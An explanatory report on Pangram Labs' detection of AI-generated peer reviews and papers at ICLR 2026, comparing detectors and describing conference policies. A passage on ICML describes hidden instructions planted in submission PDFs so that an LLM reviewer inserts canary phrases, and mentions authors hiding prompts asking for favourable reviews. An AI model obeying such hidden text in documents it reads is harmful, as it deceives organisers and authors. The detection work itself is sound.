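# Pangram Labs' analysis of AI-generated peer reviews and papers at ICLR 2026

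## How the scan came about, how it worked and what it found

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly conference and one of the most prestigious places to publish research in machine learning, the field behind today's AI systems. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran that software on almost all the papers then under consideration for the 2026 conference and their peer reviews. The software labelled 21% of the reviews "fully AI-generated", meaning it rated them as written entirely by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

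### Public reviews and a bounty

Authors submit papers to ICLR through OpenReview, the website the conference uses for reviewing. Reviewers are volunteers, and some have submitted papers of their own. They bid for the submissions they would like to read, then write a review of each paper they are assigned, with a summary, strong and weak points, questions and a score. An area chair, the researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, follows the discussion between reviewers and authors and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers in this round, just over four each. ICLR scheduled about three weeks for writing them, from 10 October to 1 November 2025. Reviewers could use an LLM as a writing aid but had to disclose it.

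ICLR posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview, without the reviewers' names, while the discussion is still going on. OpenReview also has an API that lets programs download papers and comments in bulk. Anyone with a detector and enough time could therefore run a scan like Pangram's, whereas only the organisers could do so at a conference that kept its reviews private.

Authors saw their reviews on 11 November, and complaints started almost at once. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post from those weeks, collects some of the best-known cases. One reviewer objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another insisted that a paper lacked information that it contained, and the authors eventually withdrew the paper. A third pasted in a model's answer, including its preamble. There were complaints about papers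 too. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) mentions an apparently LLM-written submission whose references were all invented, and a reviewer who asked one author 40 AI-generated questions.

These were anecdotes, and a few dozen absurd reviews out of 76,000 could have produced a week of social-media posts. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had received oddly long-winded reviews asking for non-standard statistical analyses. Neubig wanted a count and offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the whole conference for AI-generated text. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, answered the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

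Reviewers were looking up their own results from the scan by 15 November, four days after the reviews came out, according to posts that Pangram later reproduced. Bradley Emi of Pangram published the full write-up on 18 November. ICLR acknowledged the wave of complaints in its own post. Later that month *Nature* reported the findings, which is how most people outside machine learning heard of them.

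### How Pangram scanned the papers

Pangram used one procedure for papers and another for reviews, and the difference matters for reading the results.

For the papers, Emi's team first downloaded every PDF through the OpenReview API. An ordinary PDF reader mishandled line numbers, images and tables, so the team used Mistral OCR, which recognises the text on a page and outputs it as Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. LLMs often use Markdown too, so the notation might lead a detector to label text as AI-generated. The team therefore removed it and kept the plain text.

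Pangram's classifier then split each paper into segments and classified each one separately. A paper's score is the percentage of its segments that the classifier flagged as AI-generated. For example, a paper with 10 of its 40 segments flagged scores 25%.

Even a Pangram score of 100% means only that every stretch of the paper contains text that the software takes for AI-generated; people may still have written a good deal of it. NeurIPS, another big machine-learning conference, used Pangram on some of its own submissions in 2026 and warned against reading the score as the share of the paper that an LLM wrote.

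### How EditLens grades a review

The reviews went through EditLens, a newer model that Pangram then offered only to customers in a private test. EditLens puts a text into one of five classes: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, medium AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. (Pangram's names for the middle three add "or AI-assisted".)

Pangram uses five classes because many people write a draft and then ask an LLM to fix it, and a detector with only two possible answers has no category for the result. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tested Pangram's older detector in *EditLens* on human texts that an LLM had polished to varying degrees, and it almost always returned a score very near 0 or 1. They wanted a score that would rise with the amount of polishing.

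To train such a model, they needed texts for which they knew how much an LLM had changed, so they made their own. They started with product and business reviews, short stories, educational web pages and news articles that people had written before the LLM boom. The sources did not include peer reviews. For each text, they had an LLM write a full counterpart from scratch. They also had LLMs edit the human originals, using 303 instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to rewriting everything in different words. The training set had about 60,000 examples.

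Next they gave each edited text a number. One of their two methods turns the original and the edited version into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning and wording, and takes the cosine distance *d* between them. Identical texts have a distance of 0. Thai and colleagues then set two cut-offs:

- If *d* is 0.03 or less, the score is 0, and the text counts as human. Fixing a typo or adding a comma falls here.
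- If *d* is 0.15 or more, the score is 1, and the text counts as fully AI-generated.
- In between, the score is (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03), so a distance of 0.09 gives 0.5.

They chose the lower cut-off by looking through small edits by hand. They set the upper one at the value that best separated texts written entirely by an LLM from the most heavily edited human texts. To check the approach, they had three people with long exposure to AI writing compare 100 pairs of edited texts and say which text in each pair an LLM had changed more. Their choices agreed moderately well with the distances (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

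Finally, Thai and colleagues trained an existing open-source language model to predict the score from the edited text alone. This makes EditLens usable on conference reviews, where Pangram doesn't have the first drafts and has to estimate from the final text how much an LLM changed it.

"Fully AI-generated" is the top of a scale of rewriting, and a text can get that label even if a person wrote the first draft. In its own example, Pangram had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro under different instructions. Cleaning it up for a literary journal produced a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited". Making the language more vibrant gave 0.79 and "moderately edited". Rewriting it in Ishiguro's style gave 0.89 and "fully AI", although a person had supplied every idea in it.

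Those labels come from the commercial version that Pangram released a few weeks later, which has four classes. The November version had five and might have called the third text heavily edited. No natural line separates the categories, and Pangram concedes that the boundaries between them are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder.

This is a real limitation for peer review. Someone who reads a paper closely, notes their objections and has an LLM write them up could land in the same class as someone who never read the paper, because EditLens grades wording, which may not reveal who did the thinking. The feedback that Pangram collected from reviewers is a little reassuring. One reviewer, who writes in Chinese and has GPT translate into English, found two reviews in the moderate class, two in the heavy class and one in the light class, with none marked fully AI-generated.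 But that is one person, and Pangram chose which replies to show.

### The results

Out of 75,800 reviews, EditLens labelled 15,899 fully AI-generated, which is the 21%. More than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Subtracting one from the other leaves at least 29% in the three edited classes, where much of the use may have been the kind of language help that ICLR allowed. (Pangram also ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that none of them landed in the top class.)

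The AI-generated fifth of reviews affected far more than a fifth of authors, because each paper gets about four reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) reused Pangram's labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and found 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated review and at least one human one. That is two papers in five, not counting any whose reviews were all AI-generated.

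The papers appeared to contain much less AI-generated text than the reviews. Pangram scanned 19,490 papers and classed 61% as mostly human-written, meaning its classifier flagged no more than a tenth of the text. It flagged more than half the text in another 9%, and Emi counted several hundred papers as fully AI-generated. In the remaining papers, roughly 30%, it flagged between a tenth and half of the text.

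Emi notes that ICLR had rejected some fully AI-generated papers and removed them from OpenReview before Pangram could download them, so the true number of such submissions was higher. The difference is probably small, because ICLR counts 19,525 valid submissions, only 35 more than Pangram scanned. The removed papers could not have changed the percentages noticeably unless ICLR's total also excludes them.

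The figures of 21% for reviews and 9% for papers support the conclusion that AI-generated text was more common in reviews, but not any particular ratio, because they come from different tools and measure different things. The 9% is the share of papers in which one classifier flagged most of the segments. The 21% is the share of reviews that another model, grading each text as a whole, placed at the top of a scale of AI rewriting. The several hundred fully AI-generated papers, a few per cent of the total at most, are a closer match for the 21%, but even there a long paper has to test positive in segment after segment, while a review gets a single overall grade. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* concludes, roughly, that researchers hand over their reviewing more than twice as readily as their writing. It attributes the gap to workload, since people write papers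 because they want to and reviews because they have to, against a deadline. That explanation is plausible, and the gap may well be large.

### Who did the counting

Pangram had something to gain from a striking result. On 11 December, less than four weeks after the write-up, Pangram (2025) launched Pangram 3.0, which is based on EditLens, and reserved the detailed grading for paying users. Emi's November post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, which Pangram sells. *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* (Emi, 2026), published in January, lists the ICLR scan and its press coverage among the model's achievements and announces that ICLR had accepted the EditLens paper. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised nine million dollars for Pangram in July 2026.

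Pangram helped others examine its results by publishing its label for every review. Reviewers could look up their own reviews, as some did, and object in public. Researchers with no stake in the product could download the whole set, as Baumann and colleagues at Stanford and Bocconi did. But the labels can't establish who or what wrote each review, and for nearly all of the 75,800 reviews only the reviewer knows.

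### An earlier estimate in a different unit

Researchers had measured AI text in ICLR's reviews before Pangram did. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) studied four AI conferences whose reviewing took place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It estimated that LLMs had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text, depending on the conference. The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 1.6% for ICLR 2023. The ICLR 2023 reviews predate ChatGPT, so the 1.6% gives an idea of the method's background error.

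The 10.6% figure for 2024 is a share of sentences and the 21% figure for 2026 is a share of reviews, so the two figures do not show a doubling in two years.

Liang and colleagues worked from word frequencies, without classifying individual reviews. They relied mainly on adjectives because some had surged in popularity. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about 10 times. They used old reviews to estimate *P*, the probability of a given sentence if a person wrote it, and reviews they had an LLM generate to estimate *Q*, the probability of the same sentence if an LLM wrote it. They then modeled the new reviews as a blend, (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*, and found the α that made the observed sentences most likely, which gave the 10.6% figure. When they tested the method on mixtures of known composition, its estimates were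 within about two percentage points of the true share.

An α of 10.6% is compatible with very different patterns of LLM use. In 100 reviews of 20 sentences each, it would mean that an LLM had written or reworked 212 of the 2,000 sentences. Those could be ten or eleven complete reviews delegated to an LLM, or about two sentences in each of the 100 reviews. Pangram's measure would be around 11% in the first case and zero in the second. Liang and colleagues did not believe that many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write whole reviews, and they showed that having an LLM expand a reviewer's bullet points would produce the same signal.

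The share of reviews that were AI-generated also can't be used as the share of text that was. If 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, AI must have written more than 21% of the text, because fully AI-generated reviews tend to be longer than human ones and the edited reviews also contain some AI-written sentences.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) offers a better comparison because it counts reviews. It describes a classifier trained on 2021 reviews and LLM-made imitations of them, which then labelled between 1,800 and 2,000 ICLR reviews for each later year. The classifier flagged 0.1% for 2022, none for 2023, 7.3% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. The zero for 2023 suggests that these are conference years, because the reviews for ICLR 2023 were the last ones written before ChatGPT. If so, the share of AI-generated reviews had already jumped to about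 a fifth by ICLR 2025, one conference before the one Pangram scanned. But the two detectors may differ in what they count as AI-generated, so the similarity between this 20% and Pangram's 21% is weak evidence that the share had stopped rising.

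## How accurate the 21% figure is

ICLR's 2022 reviews predate ChatGPT, so any AI label that EditLens gave them should be a mistake. Emi reports that it labeled none of them fully AI-generated, about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 medium edited and 1 in 10,000 heavily edited. Pangram labeled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 fully AI-generated. Even if that label had the same error rate as the heavily edited one, EditLens would wrongly apply it to only about eight of 75,800 human-written reviews.

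That rules out the possibility that the 21% comes from EditLens mistaking ordinary human reviews for AI writing. But ICLR let reviewers use an LLM to improve their wording, and the 2022 reviews include none polished this way. Emi compares Pangram's false-positive rate to that of a DNA test, but the comparison covers only confusion between fully AI-generated and fully human text, not how often a polished review ends up in the top class.

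Outside tests also find that Pangram does well on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a comparison of detectors by two of its researchers, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. Three commercial tools, including Pangram, were reasonably accurate on medium and long passages but less accurate below 50 words. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero. Length should not be a problem at ICLR, where reviews average more than 400 words.

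### Polished reviews

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran the test that Pangram's control leaves out. They took 3,499 reviews that people had written for conferences between 2013 and 2017. They then had LLMs produce further reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156. The harder part of this collection uses five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four different prompts for each kind of review. Pangram's results on that part were:

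| How the review came about | Share labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it unaided | 0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% |
| An LLM expanded a person's key points | 92.6% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper, the conference's guidelines and extra reviewing tips | 99.3% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the guidelines alone | 97.0% |

Across the last two rows, Saha and colleagues put Pangram's detection rate for fully AI-generated reviews at 98.3%. They warn that the old human reviews come from a public dataset that Pangram may have trained on, which would make the 0% look better than it should. They doubt that this explains the result, but their reason is a figure from Pangram itself, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 on purely human text.

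The 3.1% is for careful polishing, where the prompts asked the LLM to improve grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content, and the team threw out any result more than a quarter longer than the original. The rate varied by LLM, from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for a Qwen model. When the team instead used ordinary translation software to translate reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, Pangram labelled at least 1% of them "AI" in every set-up. It labelled none of 100 reviews "AI" after someone had accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly.

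How much of the 21% could polishing explain? None of these papers does the calculation, but it is short. Let *x* be the true share of fully AI-generated reviews, and let *f* be the share of all other reviews that Pangram wrongly puts in the top class. Pangram's count then has to satisfy

0.983*x* + *f*(1 − *x*) = 0.2097, so *x* = (0.2097 − *f*) / (0.983 − *f*).

- If people wrote all the other reviews unaided, *f* is 0 and the true share is 0.2097 / 0.983, about 21.3%.
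- If an LLM polished every one of the others, *f* is 0.031 and the true share is 0.1787 / 0.952, about 18.8%.
- If every one of them went through the worst of the five models, *f* is 0.055 and the true share is about 16.7%.

Even universal polishing at the measured average would take only about two points off the headline figure.

This assumes that the experiment's error rates carry over to the ICLR scan, which they may not. Saha and colleagues tested the commercial version from early 2026, which had three labels, and counted the "AI" label, whereas Pangram's November scan used a pre-release model with five classes. The prompts ICLR's reviewers used are also unknown.

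The experiment's polishing may also have been milder than the AI editing of reviews at ICLR. Pangram labelled about 75% of the polished reviews "Human", which leaves about 22% as "Mixed". If every ICLR reviewer who didn't delegate the whole review to AI had polished it this carefully, about 18% of all reviews would have been classed as edited. Pangram classed at least 29% that way. The November model may have been more likely to label a text as edited. If it wasn't, many reviewers were getting more help than a careful polish.

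### Reviews written from a person's notes

The 92.6% in the table is a bigger problem for the 21% figure than the 3.1% is. Saha and colleagues had an LLM reduce human reviews to their key points, about 160 words on average. They then gave an LLM those points, the paper and the reviewing guidelines, and asked for a full review, which came to about 680 words. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed".

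These reviews contain a person's assessment, or at least its main points. Saha and colleagues think "mixed" describes them best, but count them as violations where a conference allows only polishing, because the LLM adds material of its own.

Pangram flags reviews that AI wrote from a person's notes at almost the same rate as reviews with no human input, so the share of each can't be calculated from its results. If half of the flagged reviews at ICLR had started as someone's notes, about 10 or 11% of all reviews would have no human assessment behind them, and Pangram's total would still be 21%.

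Careless polishing has a similar effect. Saha and colleagues found that an LLM was more likely to add new criticisms to a review when it was also given the paper, when the prompt didn't tell it to preserve the content, and when the prompt set a word limit longer than the draft, because the LLM tended to write up to that limit. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished under such loose instructions as "AI". If a third of ICLR's other reviewers had polished this way and the rest had used no LLM, the formula above would give a true share of about 15.6%. It's debatable whether some of these labels would be errors, though, since part of the criticism in those reviews came from an LLM.

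Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% may include a substantial fraction of mixed reviews, "potentially overstating the extent of policy violations". Their experiment supports that warning but can't be used to estimate the fraction, because it doesn't show how many ICLR reviewers worked from notes or polished carelessly.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people use LLMs for much more than polishing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a detector with a separate class for AI-polished text and ran it on passages from recent arXiv preprints. It classed at most 1.1% of passages as polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. They infer that people now write with LLMs in ways that differ from the polishing researchers simulate. Reviewers may behave differently from people writing papers, but the finding is consistent with LLMs having generated much of the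 text at ICLR with some human direction.

### Reviews that Pangram could have missed

Other errors push the figure down. Reviewers can try to hide their use of an LLM with a "humanizer", a tool that paraphrases AI writing to get it past detectors. Saha and colleagues tried one on fully AI-generated reviews from the easier part of their collection. Pangram labelled all of these reviews "AI" before the paraphrasing, but afterwards it labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". Most disguised reviews at ICLR would therefore still count towards the "more than half" that showed some AI involvement, but about half of them would drop out of the 21%.

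Epoch AI, a research group, found that Pangram and two competitors did well on AI text from plain prompts but missed 10% to 18% of passages written with instructions to imitate a particular style. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages from Google's Gemini.

AI-generated text is even harder to detect in mathematics. Huang and colleagues had LLMs rewrite passages from old papers, then ran text extracted from the resulting PDFs through Pangram 4, a later version of the software. By its own labels, it caught 32% of the proofs from leading commercial models and 69% of the ordinary prose. Converting page images to text, as Pangram did for ICLR's papers, did not help. With one common conversion tool, the rates were 25% and 66%. Pangram had supplied research credits for this study and for part of Saha and colleagues' testing, though both results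 were unfavorable to the company.

These failures probably affect Pangram's figures for papers more than the 21% figure for reviews. Reviews rarely contain proofs, and a reviewer who has AI write the review to save time has little reason to ask it to imitate someone's style or to pay for a paraphrasing tool. The figure of 9% for papers with mostly AI-generated text could be considerably too low, particularly in the more mathematical areas.

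### A detector that also compares ideas

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tried to separate human reviews that an LLM had refined from fully AI-generated ones by looking at what a review argues as well as at its wording. They start from the observation that different LLMs tend to make the same points about a given paper, while people come up with points that the LLMs don't. Their detector, Sem-Detect, works in three steps:

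1. An LLM breaks the review into single claims. The next step uses only the ones that express a judgement, a suggestion or a question.
2. The software turns each claim into a vector and looks for the most similar claim in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper.
3. A classifier combines these similarities with measures of wording, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. It then labels the review human, LLM-refined or AI-generated.

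The average similarity to the closest AI claim, on a scale where 1 means identical vectors, was typically about 0.73 for AI-generated reviews and about 0.64 for human reviews, whether or not an LLM had refined them. Refining a review evidently changes its wording much more than its ideas, which is why the method can work. In tests on reviews from 2021 and 2022 and their LLM-made counterparts, Sem-Detect identified 91% of the AI-generated reviews and mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of the refined ones as AI-generated.

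Duarte and colleagues then applied it to the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and compared its labels with the ones that Pangram had published:

| | AI-generated | LLM-refined or edited | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The two tools give very different results for the same reviews. Much of the gap could come from reviews that express a person's ideas in an LLM's wording. EditLens tends to put those in its top class, while Sem-Detect would be expected to put them in its middle one. If so, both tools could be roughly right, and an LLM wrote the text of about a fifth of the reviews but also supplied the opinions in a smaller share.

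But the 5% is probably too low. Sem-Detect was trained on output from four models, with only one prompt for generating reviews. When Duarte and colleagues tested it on reviews from three other models, its detection rate fell from 91% to 67%, and to 65% when the prompts were also unfamiliar. It classified most of the reviews it missed as refined. ICLR's reviewers surely used many different models and prompts. Dividing 5% by 0.65 gives a corrected share of about 8%, which is still only about a third of the EditLens figure. The true share could be higher than 8%, because the detection rate on real reviews could be lower than in either test.

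The 61% figure is also doubtful and probably too high. Besides missed AI reviews, the refined class wrongly included 35% of the purely human reviews in the original test.

Duarte and colleagues don't claim to know which tool is more accurate, since nobody has the correct labels for ICLR 2026. They report that EditLens agreed with about 70% of Sem-Detect's "AI-generated" and "human" labels, but don't report the two labels separately. Because Sem-Detect labeled 34% of reviews "human" and 5% "AI-generated", the 70% figure mostly reflects agreement about the "human" reviews.

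### Complaints from authors

To check Pangram's labels without relying on another detector, Baumann and colleagues searched all 159,775 comments that authors had posted on ICLR 2026 submissions for accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. They filtered the comments with keywords and then an LLM, and read each remaining candidate themselves. They found 58 accused reviews. Pangram had labelled 50 of them fully AI-generated and two fully human, and had put the other six in its edited classes.

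If authors had picked reviews at random, about 12 of the 58 would have carried the top label, so 50 is far more than chance would explain. Baumann and colleagues call this independent validation, which it is only if the authors judged the reviews without looking at Pangram's labels, which were online within days of the reviews. If an author looked up a suspicious review, saw "fully AI-generated" and then complained, the complaint would count as confirming the label that prompted it. Baumann and colleagues don't report when the authors posted their accusations or whether any of them mentioned Pangram. OpenReview comments are dated, so someone could repeat the check using only complaints posted before the labels appeared.

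Authors whose papers received flagged reviews often pointed to concrete evidence, such as references that don't exist, and one reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT. The eight accusations that Pangram's top label did not support were vague suspicions. This is decent evidence that the label catches blatant cases. But 58 reviews are a tiny and unusual sample compared with the 15,899 that were flagged, and people rarely complain about a review that reads well. The check is therefore weak evidence about the flagged reviews that nobody objected to, which is where reviews that AI polished or wrote up from a reviewer's notes would be.

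### The label on a single review

The 21% figure could be nearly right even if many of the individual labels are wrong. In the scenario where everyone who wrote their own review had an LLM polish it, the true share of AI-generated reviews would be 18.8%. But about 1,900 of the 15,899 flagged reviews, or one in eight, would be human-written and only polished by an LLM.

Pangram may be especially error-prone on short texts. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, Freddie deBoer (2026) describes an accusation of AI use in an old post that, according to deBoer, no LLM had written or edited. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words 100% AI-written, but labelled the whole post of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human, both with high confidence. This is one anecdote about a later version of the software, but a typical ICLR review is much closer in length to the section than to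 the whole post.

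## What conference organisers did

Having an LLM write a whole review for ICLR 2026 did not necessarily break the rules, so Pangram's 21% figure is not a count of violations. Saha and colleagues write that ICLR allowed LLMs only for polishing, but Baumann and colleagues write that it allowed them for writing reviews.

### What ICLR allowed

ICLR set two main rules on LLMs for the 2026 round, both from its Code of Ethics. Anyone who used an LLM had to disclose it, and authors and reviewers stayed responsible for whatever they submitted, including an LLM's mistakes. A violation could lead to desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without judging its merits.

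In its guidance for reviewers, ICLR described LLMs as helpful for grammar and clarity, but required reviewers to disclose their use. It said that reviews generated from scratch by an LLM might violate the Code in two ways, but did not ban them. The reviewer would bear the consequences of any falsehoods or invented facts in the text. ICLR could also desk-reject all of a reviewer's submissions if their use of an LLM breached the confidentiality of an unpublished paper.

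Baumann and colleagues' reading is therefore closer to the rules as written. A reviewer who had an LLM write the whole review, disclosed it, made sure the claims were true and kept the paper confidential broke no stated rule. Saha and colleagues' reading is understandable, because grammar and clarity were the only uses in reviewing that ICLR mentioned with approval, but it treats an example as the only use allowed.

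ICLR didn't specify which LLM services reviewers could use without breaching confidentiality, so it was unclear whether they could upload a paper to an ordinary chatbot. EditLens can't determine whether a particular reviewer broke the rules, because a review's wording doesn't show whether the reviewer disclosed using an LLM, checked its claims or kept the paper confidential.

### The organisers' reply

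ICLR responded to the complaints on 19 November 2025, the day after Emi's write-up. It announced that it would use detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for area chairs and senior area chairs to examine. Because detectors can be wrong, it promised to act on a paper only if one of these chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

ICLR said that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references would face consequences, including desk rejection of their own papers. It asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence confidentially to their area chairs. It also thanked the people who had run large-scale analyses, without naming Pangram.

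ICLR planned to finish all this within one to two weeks, then report "in a transparent manner" on the rejected papers and the "irresponsible reviewers".

### The identity leak

On 27 November, eight days into that schedule, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview's API that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but by then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, or 45% of the conference by ICLR's count, and the data was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found a commenter publicly naming reviewers on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed some reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also heard that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, the day the reviews came out.

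ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had until 6 January to read the original reviews and the authors' replies and write a recommendation.

Reassigning the papers and resetting the reviews must have made it harder to deal with AI-generated reviews. The area chairs ICLR had just asked to find them were taken off their papers halfway through the job, and their replacements had to start from the written record. If a reviewer had replaced a careless AI-generated review after an author complained, the reset would have restored the original.

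### What ICLR did about the reviews

In a retrospective published on 31 March 2026, ICLR said it had run two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs about those that both flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could treat the flag as one sign of low quality, much as they would an unusually short review. ICLR said it did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but whose judgements were reasonable.

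Requiring two detectors to agree protects against the mistakes of either one, though less so if both tend to misjudge the same heavily polished reviews. It also misses more cases, since the two together can't flag more reviews than the stricter detector does alone. In Duarte and colleagues' sample, requiring EditLens and Sem-Detect to agree would have flagged at most 5% of reviews. ICLR did not name its two detectors, and it could have flagged far fewer reviews than Pangram's 15,899.

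The retrospective does not include that number or the number of reviewers ICLR punished. The only penalty it mentions for bad reviewing is that people whom area chairs had repeatedly flagged for low-quality reviews would be removed from the reviewer pool. That is little punishment for someone who was trying to avoid reviewing. In November ICLR had threatened to reject such reviewers' papers, but it does not report rejecting anyone's paper because of a poor review.

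### Invented references

ICLR was much tougher on papers, where it had found a problem it could prove. Many submissions cited publications that did not exist or got the bibliographic details badly wrong. ICLR's software extracted each submission's references and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search.

The software raised many false alarms, such as flagging references to real papers when authors had translated their non-English titles into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people looked at each submission involved. ICLR desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

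Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so the organisers did not have to prove that an LLM had written anything. They also ran AI detection on all submissions, but used it only to alert area chairs to papers with a high proportion of LLM text.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4% of those it received. This figure covers procedural and content violations of all kinds, so it is not the number of papers rejected for AI use. ICLR says only that the reference check partly explains why the rate was higher than in past years.

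### Hidden instructions at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest conferences, found a way to get similarly hard evidence about reviews. In December 2025, it announced two sets of rules for its 2026 round because, according to its *Intro LLM Policy*, any single policy would have alienated many people. Policy A banned the use of LLMs in reviewing altogether. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to suggest strengths, weaknesses or key points. ICML's *LLM Policy* also defined which services were acceptable under Policy B, such as those that do not train on users' data, which ICLR had left open.

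Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and ICML assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said that they were happy with either. Everyone under the ban had therefore agreed to it. To find out who broke it, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission, where an LLM would read them but a person would not normally see them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how it worked:

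1. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. There are about 14 billion possible pairs.
2. The hidden text told an LLM to include both phrases in any review it wrote.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had spotted the hidden text and was merely pointing it out.

(ICLR's rules treat a related trick as misconduct. Some authors had hidden instructions telling an LLM to write a favourable review, which ICLR considers attempted collusion.)

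ICML caught and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people under Policy A. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who reviewed in return for having their own paper considered. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also found 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. It removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, so some area chairs had to find new reviewers at short notice.

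Two planted phrases in a review are stronger evidence of LLM use than a detector's result because they don't depend on how the reviewer writes. Pangram says it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 purely human texts, whereas Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure for the chance of even one wrong accusation among all the reviews under Policy A, which banned LLM use. The phrases don't show how much of a review an LLM wrote or whose opinions it contains, but this made no difference under the ban.

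The method is easy to evade, however. It catches reviewers who give the PDF to an LLM and paste the answer into the review form. It misses those who delete the odd phrases, and those who write a draft and give the LLM only that draft to polish, which Policy A also forbade. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

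The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at ICML, but that total includes reviews written under Policy B, where the organisers took no action, so the share among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. The count also missed much of the LLM use under the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the Policy A reviewers who answered an anonymous survey admitted to having used an LLM.

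### Pangram scores at NeurIPS

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track relied much more heavily on a text detector, and used it against papers. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The chairs required people to do substantially all of the writing and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes.

The NeurIPS chairs ran Pangram on the submissions, and 273 out of 969 scored 100%. This surprised them, since Pangram had earlier found only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 to be AI-generated. They then tested the tool on a control set of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. All scored below 50%.

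A flagged stretch, normally 250 to 350 words long, may still contain human writing, so the chairs reran Pangram on stretches of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But at this finer setting, only seven out of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT still reached 90%.

They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten 100-word passages from old papers in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in permitted ways, but did flag those changed in clearly forbidden ways. With only ten passages, a tool that wrongly flagged a quarter of copy-edited text would still get all ten right about once in 18 tries.

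The chairs combined the scores from the 100-word stretches with other evidence:

| Share of the paper flagged | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
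| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence |

That makes 178 desk rejections, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without appeal. The other 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to show a version history, with one version from before they used AI and one from just after, and to demonstrate that the AI had added no new substance. (These 123 papers are 12.7% of submissions, the same percentage that NeurIPS gives for papers scoring 90% or more. That may be a coincidence or a slip.)

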